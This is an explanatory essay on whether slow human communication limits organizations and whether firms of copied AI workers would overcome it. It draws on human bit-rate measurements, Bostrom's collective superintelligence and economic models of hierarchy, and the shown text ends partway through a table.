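# Communication bandwidth as the limit on organizational intelligence, and whether AI workers would remove it

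## The claim and the terms it uses

People in an organization coordinate by talking and writing to one another, which is slow and loses much of what the sender knows. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that this keeps a firm from thinking like one mind. They argue that a firm staffed by AI systems would escape the limit, because its workers could share skills by copying, pass their internal state directly to one another and pool what each had learned. The claim connects the problem of coordinating people, long studied in economics and management, with newer questions about how AI models can exchange what they know.

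In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) uses Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, as his example. Pichai learns about the company from filtered reports, dashboards, strategic summaries and the meetings he has time to attend. Google has some 200,000 employees, hundreds of products and millions of customers, so his picture of it is bound to be incomplete, and other people have mostly decided what is missing. Patel contrasts him with "mega-Sundar", an imagined central AI that runs the firm through copies of itself and learns from everything the copies see, including every customer conversation, engineering decision and market response.

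### Channels and receivers

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Picking out one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, and one of N takes log₂ N. Bandwidth is the number of bits a channel between two members carries per second. Latency is the delay between sending a message and the receiver being able to act on it. A channel with high bandwidth can still have high latency, as when a van full of hard drives takes hours to arrive. A shouted warning carries very few bits but arrives almost at once.

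Absorption is the receiver's work of taking in and using a message, and it can limit communication even when the channel is fast. A four-hundred-page report arrives by email in a second but may take two days to read. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point about brain implants in *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that the human retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and that the visual cortex extracts meaning from them. He argues that extra data would do little to speed up thought unless the neural machinery for making sense of it, which is almost the whole brain, grew as well.

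In office talk "bandwidth" often means absorption, and Patel uses the word this way too. When he writes that the human Pichai lacks the bandwidth to oversee 200,000 people, and that only the number of chips would limit an AI Pichai's bandwidth, he means how much one manager can attend to and decide. This shortage is different from a narrow channel. Adding readers relieves the shortage, but each new reader then knows something the others don't and has to pass it on. This creates a coordination cost, which is the time, computation or accuracy lost because members who divide up work must keep each other informed.

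### What copies of a model share

An AI worker could send tokens or weights. Tokens are the units of text a language model reads and writes, each a word or part of one. Weights are the numbers in the model's neural network that hold what it has learned. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and two copies started from the same checkpoint have identical weights until someone trains one of them further.

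The context is the text and other input that one running copy of the model is working from. It differs between copies, since one may be halfway through a contract negotiation while another is reading a bug report. For each token in its context, the model computes numerical vectors called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The KV cache stores these vectors and serves as the model's working memory.

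Copies of a model therefore share from the start whatever training put into the weights, but each copy keeps what it learns on the job in its own context and KV cache. It can write a lesson down in tokens for another copy to read, as an employee writes a memo. It can also hand over internal state such as the KV cache, which is called latent communication. The lesson can also be added to the weights, and then every copy that receives the new weights has it. Weight merging does this by combining the weights of separately trained copies, for example by averaging them, and distillation does it by training one model to imitate another's outputs.

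### Patel's automated firm

Patel published his essay on 31 January 2025. It concerns later AI systems that can do basically anything a human can do, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than the models of that year or emulations of particular people. He calls the essay loose speculation and gives a 25% chance that firms staffed by such systems will work roughly as he describes.

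The argument starts from the premise that AI workers can be copied. A firm today has to find, hire and train each good engineer. If the engineer is an AI model, adding another costs only the computing power to run it, and the copy has the same judgment and unwritten know-how. Because the cost of training is spread over thousands of copies, the firm can afford to train the model much more deeply, up to doctoral-level knowledge of every relevant field and familiarity with every codebase the company relies on. The firm can also copy whole teams that have worked well together and assign them to a thousand projects at once.

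Patel thinks copying would change management even more than engineering. Copies of the AI chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, set each product's strategy, review every code change and answer every customer. All of this would follow from one coherent vision, and Patel adds that the copies would have no interests at odds with the firm's.

Copying spreads one mind's judgment, and Patel proposes merging as the way to bring back what the copies learn. His argument here is close to one the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has made about models that share weights. Patel compares merging to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. Mega-Sundar would do this more efficiently, by taking in written summaries, shared internal representations or precise edits to its weights. It would constantly send out specialized, distilled copies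 and reabsorb what they had learned, until the boundary between instances began to blur.

The strongest statement in the essay concerns how these models would talk. They would communicate through their internal representations, as the layers inside a single network already do, and Patel concludes that there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." He doesn't spell out the reasoning, but it seems to go like this. A sentence is a partial summary of what the speaker has in mind, and the listener has to reconstruct the rest. If the sender's internal state itself goes across, and the receiver is an exact copy that uses the same internal code, then nothing goes missing in the wording and nothing in the interpretation. (A footnote hedges this by suggesting that discrete tokens may be worth keeping, because they force a sender to compress.)

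Patel argues that people spend years or decades learning what their predecessors knew because they can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as collective brains that innovate more when information flows more freely through them. Patel says an AI firm would have a far larger population than any present company, with perfect transfer of knowledge within it, and would look from outside like a unified intelligence.

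The firm would also tend to grow. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because they save on the costs of using the market, and if internal costs fall, firms can get bigger. Patel does not predict that one company would take over the whole economy, because planning inside a firm needs an outside check, which profits and losses supply. He expects the gap in knowledge between managers and shareholders to widen, because the AI managers would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

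Some steps of this argument are more secure than others. Software can be copied, so the copying step requires only that someone build a model worth copying. Merging also requires that the copies learn something lasting from their work, because otherwise they have nothing to bring back except notes. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, himself treated it as open whether models would soon learn on the job under their own direction. He reasoned that if they would, the laboratories' effort to train workplace skills into them beforehand was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not imminent.

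The essay's case for lossless messages applies to a model receiving the state of an exact copy of itself. But many of the workers in the imagined firm are specialized distilled models, whose weights differ from the centre's and from each other's. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the "no miscommunication" claim holds between models with different weights.

### Bostrom's loose and tight collectives

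Bostrom described much of this a decade earlier, in more cautious terms. The third chapter of *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human minds. It could do what a human mind does, but much faster. Its intelligence could be of a higher quality, as a human's is compared with a chimpanzee's. Or it could be a collective of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system.

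Firms, work teams and academic communities are collective intelligences in Bostrom's terms, but they fall well short of collective superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductory articles on AI risk, explains that corporations can design every part of a smartphone because the task breaks into many pieces small enough for a person to handle, but that Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any human group so far.

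Bostrom writes that a collective superintelligence could be loosely or tightly integrated. His example of the loose kind is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication and coordination technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's rank appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. New ideas would appear very quickly, though people there would communicate no better than we do.

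Bostrom then supposes that integration gradually increases. The collective "may eventually become a unified intellect", a single large mind rather than a loose assemblage of smaller ones. The inhabitants of MegaEarth could move in that direction by developing better communication technology and better ways for many people to work together on a hard problem. With enough integration, the collective could become a quality superintelligence. He puts this tentatively, and in this passage he gives no measure of integration and no threshold at which many minds become one. He adds in a note that he means the functional properties of a unified intellect and leaves aside whether it would be conscious.

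Collectives do well when a task divides into parts that members can solve in parallel and check independently, as in building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. Bostrom suspects that a loosely integrated collective of any size would fail at some problems with so many interdependencies that no step can be verified alone. AISafety.info gives the example of ten thousand average physicists, who would probably fail to invent general relativity even though Einstein succeeded.

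*Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, adds that a collective generally has more communication overhead between its parts than a single fast mind does, and that organizations are notably slower than their members. If someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee can react at once, but any thinking by the company happened months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures.

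Bostrom's chapter already lists many of the advantages Patel describes, as separate items. Software can be copied quickly and accurately. A group of identical programs with a common goal would avoid the conflicts of purpose that human groups have. A billion copies could periodically synchronize their databases, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour.

Bostrom says that direct transfer of memories requires a standard format for representing them, and he thinks that even the first computer emulations of human brains would lack one. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so people use language to put their thoughts into shared symbols that other brains can use. Copies of an AI model made from the same checkpoint start with a common format, which is why comparing firms of people with firms of AI models is worthwhile.

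### Four questions inside one claim

The full claim is that slow communication holds organizations back, and that AI workers would remove this obstacle and form something like one mind. It holds only if the answer to each of four questions is yes. The questions require different evidence, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next.

One question is whether human bandwidth is low. Measurements of how fast people speak, read, type and make choices bear directly on this, but the answer depends heavily on where one measures. For example, the retina sends signals at an enormous rate, which is a separate quantity from the rate at which a person can use a written page.

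Even if communication bandwidth is low, it isn't necessarily what limits organizations. Bostrom names three limits on a collective's intelligence: the abilities of its members, the overheads of communication between them, and distortions such as status games, concealment and falsified information. A firm that increased its bandwidth would still have the other two limits.

These are hard to tell apart from the outside. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter argued that science is limited mainly by its organization, because researchers cannot absorb or even know of most of what their field produces. By his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one of them observed that all the proposed explanations fit the same facts.

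Three kinds of evidence can be more informative. Economic models show how communication costs would affect the size and shape of a firm. Laboratory experiments vary who can talk to whom while keeping the task the same, and field studies follow real firms as communication becomes faster or cheaper.

We need experiments on models to find out whether AI channels are wider in a way the receiver can use. A KV cache holds far more bits than the sentence a model would write in its place, but its size doesn't measure how much it communicates, just as the retina's 10 million bits don't measure how much a person takes in by reading. The test is whether the receiving model does the task better, faster or more cheaply than it would have with text. The performance of AI teams that write to each other in ordinary language is the baseline, and experiments with latent communication, distillation and weight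 merging test the alternatives.

The final question is whether wider channels would produce a single mind. This is partly empirical, since one could test whether a tightly connected collective solves problems that can't be divided. But it also depends on what should count as a single mind, which is a philosophical question, and especially on whether shared information is enough. Two negotiators could have complete access to each other's thoughts and still want different things. Bostrom lists shared goals and shared memory as separate advantages of digital minds, and a wider channel by itself supplies only shared memory.

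## How fast people can send and take in information

Counting bits as log₂ N works only when all N options are equally likely, which is seldom true of what people say or do. Entropy covers the general case. It is the average uncertainty about what comes next:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of an action a, and the sum runs over every possible action. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who knows its bias can usually guess the result.

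Applying the formula to a person requires deciding which actions count as different. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give the example of someone scratching a toe. Measuring the movement in microns instead of centimetres raises the entropy, though the person has done nothing more. Setting a task avoids this problem. When someone is typing a copy of a manuscript, it matters which key they hit, but not whether they hit it a millisecond later. The information rate counts only the variation that matters for the task, and mistakes lower it.

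Their main example is an advanced typist, who manages 120 words a minute. With 5 characters to a word and about 1 bit to a character, that gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Ten bits amount to a choice among 1,024 equally likely options. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

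### How much a letter carries

That calculation depends mostly on the figure of 1 bit per character. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, and the typist's rate would be nearly 48 bits per second. But English is highly predictable, and typists rely on this. Zheng and Meister note that typing speed drops sharply when typists have to copy random characters.

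Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured this predictability in 1951 with a guessing game. A person sees the start of a passage and guesses the next character until she gets it right, then moves to the next. Someone who would guess in exactly the same order could rebuild the whole text from the number of guesses each character took, so the entropy of those counts puts an upper limit on the information in the text. Shannon got 1.3 bits per character, apparently with his wife as the only subject.

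In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The share of first guesses that were right rose from fewer than 20% with no context to nearly 80% with about a hundred characters of context. Extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22 bits per character, and language models had by then lowered the upper limit to 1.08. Smaller experiments had produced values of 1.6 and above, so the last digit is unreliable, but "about 1 bit" is a fair round number.

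### Speech

One might expect speech to be much faster than typing, because the voice evolved for communication. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading aloud translations of the same 15 short texts, and measured each person's speed in syllables per second. They used separate collections of written text to estimate how many bits a syllable carries in each language, given the syllable before it in the same word. They then multiplied the two to get an information rate in bits per second.

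A syllable carries 4.8 bits in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, and speakers of languages with less informative syllables say more of them per second. Speakers average 6.6 syllables and 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5 bits per second. Information rates converge only modestly, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 13%, compared with 17% for speech rates. Coupé and colleagues suggest that dense syllables spoken quickly would be hard for both speakers and listeners, though they measured only speakers.

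These were native speakers reading texts they had practised. According to *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech*, people speaking a second language articulate more slowly and use more syllables for the same text, so they convey substantially less information per second. Many meetings in international firms presumably run at this lower rate.

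Zheng and Meister list 39 bits per second for speech and 13 for listening to English. The figures differ because they come from different calculations, so they don't show that people talk three times faster than anyone can listen. The speech figure, from Coupé and colleagues, accounts for predictability only within a word, so hearing "salt and" doesn't help predict "pepper". The listening figure is based on an estimate like Shannon's, in which someone guessing the text can use spelling, grammar and meaning over a long stretch. It combines 1 bit per character with a rate of 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for narrating an instructional presentation.

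Speed also accounts for some of the difference. Coupé and colleagues cut out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. If an English word averages one and a half syllables, 160 words a minute is only 4 syllables per second, compared with their 6.6. By this rough estimate, pace and redundancy contribute about equally to the threefold gap. Coupé and colleagues say that a longer context would refine their estimate. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper on comparing animal communication with speech, describes the 39 bits as a phonetic figure and cites an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo of about 13 bits per second at the level of words. The word-level estimate is more sensible for what one colleague tells another.

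### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister converted figures from published studies, sports records and game statistics into bits per second, and ran no experiments of their own.

| Activity | Mainly tests | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorizing binary digits for 5 minutes | taking in | 5 |
| Responding to one of several flashing lamps | both | 5 |
| Tetris, top players | both | 7 |
| Typing English | both | 10 |
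| Rapid arm movements between targets | putting out | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | taking in | 12 |
| Listening to English | taking in | 13 |
| Memorizing the order of a shuffled deck | taking in | 18 |
| Reading English | taking in | 28–45 |
| Recognizing drawings of objects | taking in | 30–50 |
| Speaking, 17 languages | putting out | 39 |

The values differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The reading figure looks too high, since it corresponds to roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), a paper comparing human attention with the amount of text AI models can process, uses 238 words a minute as its central estimate for adults. At that pace, people take in about 20 bits per second.

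Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving provides the neatest evidence that people take in information about as slowly as they put it out. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the player looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds and spent the rest turning it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at 12 bits per second, then acted on them at about 9. If slow hands were the bottleneck, he would have needed far less time to look than to turn. Having to remember the cube doesn't seem to explain the slow looking, since card memorizers have to retain the order of a deck for five minutes and still take it in at 18 bits per second.

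The senses take in information much faster than people can send it. Each of the eye's colour-sensitive cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million in each eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Circuits in the retina compress this to 100 million or less in the optic nerve, which is consistent with Bostrom's figure of nearly 10 million for the retina. The rate drops by a factor of about 100 million between the eye's receptors and the typist's keystrokes, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody has a good explanation for the drop.

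### Would a faster wire help?

If these measurements are right, people would still compose at about ten bits per second and absorb ten or twenty, even with a faster connection between them. Zheng and Meister make this argument against Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants and who has complained that communicating through the fingers is too slow. They predict that his brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about ten bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. They think our inner life only seems far richer than speech, because we could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second and it feels as though all of them were available at once.

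The evidence for this part of the argument is thinner. The main example of thinking without sensory input or movement is the game Twenty Questions, in which twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one of about a million things, and the player chooses it within a few seconds. This gives a rough measure of the information in the player's final choice, but how much thinking came before it is unknown.

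*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes between the signals an implant can record, the brain states software can decode from them, and the messages a person can form and confirm. A speech implant might pick up a word that its user is only considering, reading silently or trying to suppress. The user has to decide which words they mean to say, and can do so only as fast as people make such decisions, so adding electrodes speeds up the recording much more than the deciding.

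Jiang expects large gains from implants at first, especially for people with damaged nerves or muscles, and diminishing returns after that. The implants that Zheng and Meister review are slow enough to leave room for such gains. One decodes imagined handwriting at 1.5 bits per second, and another decodes attempted speech at 62 words a minute, about half the typist's pace. Jiang has no new measurements, and he treats whether people have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings as an open empirical question. Still, colleagues who can talk and type already have the abilities these implants are meant to restore, so they would gain much less from one.

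Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, went further and told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the limit. Existing measurements can't settle this guess about future technology, because they all come from people using ordinary bodies and senses.

### What the figure leaves out

Most objections to the 10-bit figure concern unconscious processing. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten samples a second.

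That sum is too high because it assumes that the joints move independently and that every position is equally likely. Most of the movement also serves a single choice, such as walking to the door, and Zheng and Meister's measure counts only the choice. Controlling posture hardly matters to organizations anyway. Unconscious learning might matter more, since a new employee may unknowingly learn a good deal from how a colleague behaves. In *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Neith quotes Meister as accepting that unconscious processing could in principle be faster, but saying that he knows of no demonstrated case.

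The closest thing to a counterexample is a 1970 report of a woman who could memorize one random pattern of dots and, on a later day, fuse it with a second pattern shown to her other eye. That would require taking in about 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no supporting study has appeared in the decades since. Even if it were true, the senses would take in information ten million times faster than she did.

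Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, worries in Neith's article that experiments may use tasks too simple to show what the brain can do. This seems a fair point about management. Nobody has measured how fast, in bits per second, an executive judges whether a plan will work, and it isn't obvious what would count as the correct answer.

### A briefing and a thousand reports

Communication is easier between two people than in a large group. A person can speak to a thousand others without slowing down, but can't follow what all of them say.

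Suppose someone gives an hour-long briefing at 160 words a minute without interruption. That is 9,600 words, or 48,000 characters at 5 to a word. At 1 bit per character, the briefing carries about 48,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. At Coupé and colleagues' rate of 39 bits per second, assuming no pauses, it would carry about 140,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could deliver either version in under two milliseconds.

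Suppose that 1,000 colleagues each write a 1,000-word report every week. If their manager reads each report once at 238 words a minute, without pausing, the million words take her 70 hours. The same connection delivers those words, about 5 million bits, in a twentieth of a second, so making the network a thousand times faster would save her less than a twentieth of a second. At 700 words a minute she could finish in 24 hours, but Zheng and Meister note that comprehension suffers at that speed. If Google's 200,000 employees each wrote one such report, reading them all at 238 words a minute would take her almost seven years of 40-hour weeks.

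The reading time is proportional to the assumed length of the reports. A manager could read 100-word summaries of all thousand reports in 7 hours. But the writers would have to decide what to leave out, and the manager couldn't check their decisions without reading the full reports. Economists have built models of the firm around this kind of limit on what one person can process.

### What bits don't measure

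Bits measure how hard a message is to predict, not whether it matters to a decision. A page of random letters carries four or five times as many bits as a page of English but is useless to a reader. The manager may need only one sentence from the million words, such as a warning that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. She doesn't know which sentence it is until she reads it or someone who knows what she needs points it out.

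The number of bits in a message also depends on the reader. A colleague who has worked on a project for years could guess much of a report about it in advance, so the report carries fewer bits for her than for a newcomer, although she still has to read it. Shared background can also make a very short message enough. Jiang describes a sentence as something that points to and updates what both speakers already know. "Same as last time" can settle a contract if both people remember the last one. Close colleagues can therefore get a lot done with few bits, which is a reason to be careful with the low human figures. Copies of an AI model have far more in common from the start, since their trillions of bits of weights are identical.

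Finally, some knowledge never gets put into words. Jiang gives the example of playing the piano. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would work only if it fit that person's hands, muscle control and previous experience, so he thinks implants might speed up practice but couldn't replace it. His argument doesn't cover facts and concepts, and much of what people know at work probably lies between those and physical skills. An experienced negotiator may sense that the other side is about to give way without being able to say what she noticed. A faster channel for words wouldn't help her pass that on, and a junior colleague would probably have to learn it by sitting beside her through many negotiations.

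## What economic models say communication costs do to a firm

A manager who can't read a thousand reports can divide them among other people, but those people then have to tell her what they found. Economists have been building theoretical models of this problem since the early 1970s. In each model, they assume that communication uses up a particular resource, such as a reader's time, and work out what kind of firm would cope best. One can then set that communication cost to zero and see how the firm changes, which is roughly the thought experiment in Patel's essay.

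### Reading in parallel

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged a firm by how many managers it needed and how long it took to turn incoming information into a decision. In one example, managers pick the best of N investment projects. In one step, a manager takes a proposal from her inbox, compares it with the best she has seen so far and keeps the better one. Sending her choice to a colleague takes no time, but the colleague needs a step to read it.

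Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, explain how the fastest arrangement works. P managers first read N/P proposals each. Then every second manager sends her favourite to a neighbour, who compares it with her own. Half of them are still working at this point, and they pair up again in the same way until only one is left. If P is a power of two and divides N, the delay is

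N/P + log₂ P steps

For 1,024 proposals this gives:

| Managers | Steps reading proposals | Steps reading colleagues' results | Total delay | Total reads by all managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 37 | 1,055 |
| 512 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1,535 |

The first 31 extra managers make the firm 28 times as fast. The next 480 only about triple that speed, and doubling the staff to 1,024 wouldn't help, since the job would still take 11 steps (1 + 10). A flat organization is much slower. If 32 managers all report directly to one boss, she has to read their 32 results one after another, and the job takes 64 steps. With 512 managers, it would take 514.

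A faster connection would change none of these numbers, because the model already assumes that sending a message takes no time or work. Giving all the managers a single shared memory would go further, since nobody would have to read a colleague's message. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, describes this case, which comes from computer science, and remarks that communication between the processors becomes trivial or even a vacuous idea. The delay falls only slightly, from 11 steps to log₂ N, or 10, while the total work falls by a third, from 1,535 reads to 1,023 comparisons. Shared memory is about as close as this literature gets to Patel's copies that exchange internal states.

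AI workers could make each step shorter. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites a 2024 estimate that AI models take in information and produce output 10 to 100 times faster than people. At the lower figure, eleven steps would take about as long as one human step does now. This large gain would come from the workers' speed and have little to do with how well they are connected.

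Schulte and Grüner added mistakes to the model. Suppose each manager comparing two proposals keeps the worse one 1% of the time. By their formula, 512 managers still find the best of 1,024 proposals about 90% of the time, because the best proposal only has to survive ten comparisons. A manager working alone would find it less than 10% of the time, because it has to survive hundreds of comparisons if she reads it early. So dividing up the work can make the answer more accurate as well as faster, at least for tasks like this one. Finding a maximum is unusually easy to divide, because the best of several groups' favourites is always the best overall, but many of a firm's decisions can't be divided this way.

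### Why a firm with free communication might still have divisions

Radner modeled a firm that makes a single decision, while Van Zandt modeled a head office that keeps reallocating a resource among n shops whose needs change over time. He gave the processors a shared memory so that any benefit from delegating decisions would have to come from reducing delay rather than communication costs.

If the head office does everything, each allocation among n shops takes 4 + log₂ n periods to compute. With 1,024 shops that is 14 periods, so the shops receive resources according to what they needed 14 periods ago. If the firm instead groups them into 32 divisions of 32 shops, each division can allocate its own share in 4 + log₂ 32 = 9 periods. The head office allocates resources between divisions using information that is 18 periods old, and the firm does about 4% more computing overall. Van Zandt found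 that the firm with divisions typically has lower costs per shop and a larger optimal size.

In his model the divisions are parts of a computation, which he calls offices to distinguish them from the people who work there, so a single large mind could have divisions too. Some of its parts would act on information before the whole mind had processed it, even though every part can read the same memory. This looks like a problem for Patel's mega-Sundar, which is supposed to run everything from one coherent, current picture.

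Delay also limits how large a firm should be. In Van Zandt's model, if managers' time costs anything, the cost per shop is lowest at a particular firm size, which is smaller when conditions change faster. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, find that large firms have two informational advantages: they can spread different risks, and they can share information and its costs. The one informational disadvantage is that processing takes time, so decisions rely less on recent information.

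### Specialists and their languages

In Radner's model, a proposal takes one step to read, whoever reads it. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont's *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994) makes the time depend on the reader, because people who specialize in one kind of information absorb it faster.

Suppose a decision requires reading a legal file and a technical file. A generalist needs 30 minutes for each, or an hour in total. Two specialists need 15 minutes each, and one then spends 10 minutes absorbing the other's conclusions, for a total of 40 minutes of work. Using specialists takes less work as long as absorbing those conclusions takes less than 30 minutes. When there are many specialists, someone has to combine their findings, which is how a hierarchy arises in the model. According to *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, a firm in models of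 this kind may hire more managers to handle a faster flow of tasks as well as to finish each task sooner.

Making messages free to send would not help the two specialists. If they could absorb each other's conclusions instantly, they would need 30 minutes instead of 40, and they would benefit from specializing even more narrowly. If they could absorb everything instantly, including the original files, one person could do the whole job and would not need colleagues. "Free communication" can therefore mean more specialists or none, depending on whether it speeds up only the reading of colleagues' messages or all reading.

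Specialists also tend to develop their own vocabulary. Kenneth Arrow argued in *The Limits of Organization* (1974) that members of an organization share a code for communicating efficiently, and that they can't recover what they invest in learning it. This makes an organization slow to change its code even when a better one is available. Jacques Crémer, Luis Garicano and Andrea Prat (2007) modelled a firm's choice between a common technical language, which helps its units coordinate, and a separate language for each unit that is better adapted to its own work, as Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek summarize it in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008).

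Suppose a sales office receives four kinds of request. Half are of kind A, a quarter are B, and an eighth each are C and D. If the office gives the shortest codes to the most common kinds, it needs 1.75 bits per request on average. An engineering office receives the same kinds in the opposite proportions, so with its own code it also averages 1.75 bits. The best code for both offices to share averages 2 bits, a seventh more, but with separate codes someone has to translate messages between the offices. If each translation adds the equivalent of 2 bits, the shared code uses fewer bits overall once more than one message in eight crosses between offices.

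If the channel were very wide, a quarter of a bit would not matter, and a common language would clearly be better. People would still have to learn it. Copies of an AI model made from the same checkpoint would not, but the specialized models in Patel's firm might have to if separate training makes their codes diverge.

### Passing hard problems upward

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Garicano studied the time experts spend helping others. In his model, workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Ide and Talamàs use a simple two-level version of this model.

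Each worker takes on one problem per period and can solve it with probability z. If she can't, she asks her manager, who spends a fraction h of the period on each request whether or not she knows the answer. With n workers the manager can expect n(1 − z) requests, which take up hn(1 − z) of her time. She is fully occupied when this equals 1, so her span, the number of workers she can support, is

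n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

If helping with a problem takes a manager 0.2 of a period and workers pass up a quarter of their problems, one manager can support 1 / (0.2 × 0.25) = 20 workers. Halving the helping time to 0.1 raises that number to 40.

Suppose the manager can solve 95% of all problems. Working separately, she and her 20 workers would solve about 16 problems per period. Working together, they solve 19, because every problem she could solve gets solved, although she no longer takes on any of her own. As the helping time approaches zero, one expert can support any number of workers, and output per person approaches 0.95. Perfect communication can therefore raise everybody only to the level of the best expert.

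Workers also decide how much to learn, and easier communication affects that choice in the opposite way from easier learning. If asking becomes easier, workers have less reason to learn things themselves. Suppose that halving the helping time leads them to pass up 40% of problems instead of 25%. The span then rises only from 20 to 25, and the manager makes more of the decisions. If knowledge becomes easier to acquire instead, workers learn more and ask less. If they pass up only 10% of problems, the span rises to 50 with the original helping time, and workers have more autonomy. Economists have since looked for both effects in real firms.

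Copying a skilled AI is an extreme case of making knowledge cheaper to acquire. If every worker were a copy of the expert, each would solve 95% of problems without asking anybody. The firm would produce as much per worker as it would with free communication, but without needing any communication. Some of the gains Patel expects from an AI firm would therefore come from copying alone, without unusually high bandwidth between workers.

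### Adding AI workers to the models

Ide and Talamàs added AI to Garicano's model as a technology that turns computing power into any number of workers, all with the same level of knowledge. An AI can do routine work under a human expert or answer questions from human workers. But no firm in the model puts an AI in charge of other AIs, because the AI at the top could solve only the problems that the AIs below it had already solved.

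In this model, an AI is basic if it knows about as much as people who were workers before it arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as the experts did. Basic AI takes over routine work and pushes some people into helping others with hard problems. Advanced AI takes over that helping role and pushes some people into routine work. In both cases the most knowledgeable people gain, because they can apply their expertise through a large supply of cheap workers. The least knowledgeable gain from advanced AI, which gives them cheap help, but lose from basic AI, which competes with them. An AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable most, but total output is lower than with an AI that can also work by itself.

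AI changes the supply of knowledge in this model but not the cost of communicating, because the helping time h stays the same. An AI is a perfect substitute for a person with the same knowledge, so giving help takes as much of the AI's time as it would of that person's. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful, which makes human time the scarce resource when people and AI work together.

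In this economic model, knowledge also means general problem-solving skill, the kind that training puts into an AI's weights. This definition leaves out information that one copy of an AI has seen and another hasn't. A copy negotiating a contract may urgently need to know about a bug that another copy has just found, even though the two are equally skilled. The conclusion that AIs never need to consult other AIs depends on this omission.

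*The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the assumption that everyone's knowledge can be ranked from low to high. In its model, a problem has two kinds of difficulty, and solving it requires enough knowledge of both kinds. Suppose a person has enough of the first kind of knowledge for 90% of problems and enough of the second for 50%, and an AI has the opposite strengths. If the two difficulties are independent, each solves 45% of problems alone. Combining the person's knowledge of the first kind with the AI's knowledge of the second would solve 81%. Fully combining their knowledge is probably harder than this example assumes, but the example shows why they would want to try. The model can also describe two AIs, so the AIs in an all-AI firm would have a reason to communicate if their strengths differed.

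Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, changes the cost of coordination itself. Each worker takes up some of the manager's time, and AI tools reduce this, but perhaps only down to a floor f:

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share of the manager's time that each worker takes without AI, K is the amount of AI the firm has, and γ measures how effective that AI is. The manager's span is 1/c. To match the earlier example, suppose c₀ is 0.05, which gives a span of 20.

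| γK | Span with a floor of 0.01 | Span with no floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 56 | 100 |
| 99 | 96 | 2,000 |
| Without limit | approaches 100 | grows without limit |

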